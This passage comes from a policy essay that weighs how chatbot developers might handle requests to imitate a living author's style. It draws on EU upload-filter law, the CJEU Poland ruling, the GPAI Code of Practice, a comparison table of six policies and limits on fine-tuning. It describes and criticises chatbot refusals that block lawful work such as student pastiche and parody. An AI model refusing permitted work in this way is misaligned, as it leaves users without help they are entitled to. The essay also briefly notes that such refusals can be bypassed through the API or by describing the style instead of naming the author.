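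Users can often get an imitation anyway by describing the author's traits, but this wrongly favors sellers over students. A student who can list Pallister's habits accurately has already done most of the exercise. A seller can reuse one description, so an hour spent writing it adds only three minutes to each of twenty novels.

OpenAI has blocked names before. In 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off when it had to write certain people's names, including those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Many of the people affected had complained that ChatGPT defamed them, according to Willison in *names make ChatGPT grind to a halt*. The block was meant to deal with false statements, but it also hindered anyone who wanted to discuss Zittrain's work. It applied only to the ChatGPT apps, not to OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. If the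 style refusals have the same gap, a seller with some technical skill can get around them by using the API.

### Upload filters in EU law

The EU has already had to decide how much lawful expression a copyright filter may block. Under Article 17 of Directive 2019/790, a platform such as YouTube is liable for infringing uploads unless it has tried to get a licence, done its best to keep out works that copyright owners have identified, and quickly removed anything they report. A large platform can hardly do this without automatic filters.

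Article 17(7) limits those filters. Cooperation between platforms and copyright owners must not keep lawful uploads off a site, and users must be able to rely on the exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The new copyright directive* (2019) adds that platforms and copyright owners apparently cannot override these rules by contract. If Pallister's publisher licensed her novels to a story-sharing platform on condition that it removed every story like output B, that condition would probably conflict with Article 17(7).

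Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to strike down the filtering duties because they threatened freedom of expression. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court agreed that filtering uploads in advance restricts that freedom. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative to automatic filters. But the Court upheld the duties because it found enough safeguards in the directive.

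One safeguard is the ban on blocking lawful uploads. The Court said that a filter that might not "distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful content, and so could block lawful communication, would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Another safeguard is the right to complain about a blocked upload. A person must review the decision, and the user can then take the dispute to an out-of-court body or a judge. The Court added that safeguards matter even more when the process is automated.

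A style-level filter would do worse under this test than a search for copied wording, which blocks a lawful parody only by mistake. The filter is designed to block output B even though B is lawful, so making it more accurate would not solve the problem.

These rules bind sharing platforms. A main purpose of these services is to store large amounts of protected material uploaded by users and give the public access to it, and they organise and promote that material for profit. The rules do not bind chatbots, which write a new text for one person. The Court was also reviewing duties that legislation had placed on platforms, while no law clearly required OpenAI to refuse.

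The comparison is also imperfect because a blocked upload is something a person has already made, while a chatbot that refuses only withholds help. The refusal is less serious because the user can still write the pastiche without the chatbot, though it does harm someone who can't. The digital rights group EFF warned that legal risk would push platforms towards error-prone filters that catch lawful speech. Chatbot companies face similar pressure but don't have to provide the safeguards.

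A developer could still adopt some of them voluntarily. It could publish its rule on style and tell users when that rule has blocked a request. Having a person review every refusal would probably cost too much, but staff could check a random sample and publish how many of the blocked requests were harmless.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's separate guidance for AI developers does not restrict style. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a copyright policy, and they can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. In its copyright chapter, written by a group led by Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), companies that sign promise technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content "in an infringing manner". They also promise to prohibit infringing uses in their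 terms or, if the model is open source, to warn users about them.

This commitment clearly covers output D, which copies passages, and may also cover output C, which retells Pallister's plot. It does not cover output B, because B reproduces nothing that copyright protects. Communia (2025), which campaigns for the public domain, notes that the final code no longer has a measure against memorisation inside the model. A developer can therefore try to meet the commitment by filtering outputs for protected expression, while letting users imitate Pallister's style as much as they like.

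OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list of signatories. The code is unlikely to explain why ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors in July 2026, because Gemini, Claude and Copilot, whose developers also signed, did not refuse.

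The code lets copyright owners complain when a company breaks its commitments, but gives users no way to complain about a filter that blocks too much. In *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (March 2026), members of the European Parliament called for measures closer to Article 17(7) that would target infringing AI outputs without preventing lawful ones, including private uses, criticism, parody and pastiche.

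That resolution is not binding. In its reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), the European Commission promised a study of how technology can prevent infringing outputs "without affecting legitimate uses". It plans to use the results to help put the code's copyright measures into practice. Even a binding version of Parliament's request might not apply to a company that chooses to refuse style requests, because Parliament asked for measures against infringement.

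### Six policies and four users

Suppose four people ask a chatbot for help. A student wants a page in Pallister's style to analyse. A parodist wants a scene in which Pallister's narrator assembles a damp flat-pack wardrobe, including one well-known line from *The Ferry Register*. Pallister wants a rough draft of a new scene in her own style. A seller wants twenty novels like output B.

The table assumes that each policy works as intended and that everyone starts by naming Pallister. The rule against misleading attribution allows the chatbot to write the story but not to credit it to Pallister or claim that she approved it.

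| Policy | Student | Parodist | Pallister | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Gets the page | Gets the parody | Gets the draft | Gets the novels |
| Expression-level filters | Gets the page | Gets the parody, but may lose the borrowed line | Gets new scenes, but may not get her own published passages | Gets the novels, because they copy nothing protected |
| Rule against misleading attribution | Gets the page | Gets the parody if the joke is clear | Gets the draft | Gets the novels, but no false byline |
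| Refusal for living authors | Has to study a dead author instead | Gets no parody of Pallister | Gets no draft unless she proves who she is | Has to describe her style without naming her |
| Refusal for all named authors | Gets no imitation of any author | Gets no parody of any named author | Gets no draft unless she proves who she is | Has to describe her style without naming her |
| Output style classifier | Gets no close imitation | May get the parody if it exaggerates enough | Gets no draft unless she proves who she is | Has to edit the text or use another chatbot |

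The two refusal policies differ most in how they affect students. A rule limited to living authors protects people who still have new books to sell, and it still lets students request imitations of Dickens and Christie. Extending the rule to all named authors may help a few heirs, but it would also block imitations of Dickens, which protects nobody's income.

A style filter that uses a distance measure such as Burrows's Delta could allow the broadest parody and block a subtler one. In the earlier example, Pallister's novels had a z-score of 2.0 for "and", and output B had 1.4, a gap of 0.6. If a parodist exaggerates this habit until the score reaches 4.0, the gap is 2.0. Any reader would recognise the target, but on this word the parody is further from Pallister's style than output B is.

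Pallister's own request is plausible. Michigan Public's *AI is contentious among authors* (2024) cites an Authors Guild poll in which 13% of authors said they used AI, and reports that some authors had tried to train models on their own writing. The Guild thinks fine-tuning a model on one's own books arguably raises fewer ethical concerns, though it still wants authors to disclose it. The Guild's advice, updated in 2026, still covers the practice.

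A developer could check Pallister's identity and let her use the model to write in her own style, but it would then have to decide whether a co-author, a ghostwriter or her children could use it too. Since the law gives nobody ownership of the style, the developer would have to make up its own ownership rules.

None of the six policies reliably stops the seller. Refusals would probably deter careless sellers. Kurkowski's *How Writers Can Protect Their Work From AI Exploitation* describes two romance authors who left AI prompts in their finished books, along with revision notes that mentioned other authors' styles. A more careful seller would describe the style instead of naming the author, or use another chatbot.

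If the seller's covers don't mislead buyers about who wrote the books, the books are probably lawful, and whether to stop them is a policy choice about competition. If the covers falsely name Pallister as the author, the attribution rule targets that deception, but the seller can type her name on the title page without the chatbot's help. Online shops are better placed to catch this. According to the Authors Guild, Amazon requires people who self-publish through it to disclose AI-generated text to the company, but does not show that information to shoppers.

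Expression-level filters and attribution rules therefore have an advantage over refusals. They barely hinder the student, the parodist and Pallister, and they mostly target conduct that is already unlawful. Refusals make work harder for all three and delay a determined seller by perhaps an hour.

### Limits on fine-tuning

A developer can also limit author-specific fine-tuning. Customers of a fine-tuning service upload their training files, so the developer can search the files for Pallister's novels before training starts. Searching for copied wording works well because the files have to contain her sentences, and mixing in other writers' books would not hide them.

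This rule would not affect the student or the parodist, since neither needs to train a model. Pallister could still fine-tune a model on her own books after showing that she wrote them. The seller would lose the easiest way to get the best imitations, at least from that company. A developer would also have a legal reason for the rule, since this kind of fine-tuning is harder to defend as fair use.

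The rule would need an exemption for research, since it would otherwise have blocked the 50-author experiment. The rule also can't stop a seller who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and fine-tunes it on a private computer. That seller would still have to copy Pallister's novels to train the model, and she could sue over those copies if she found out.
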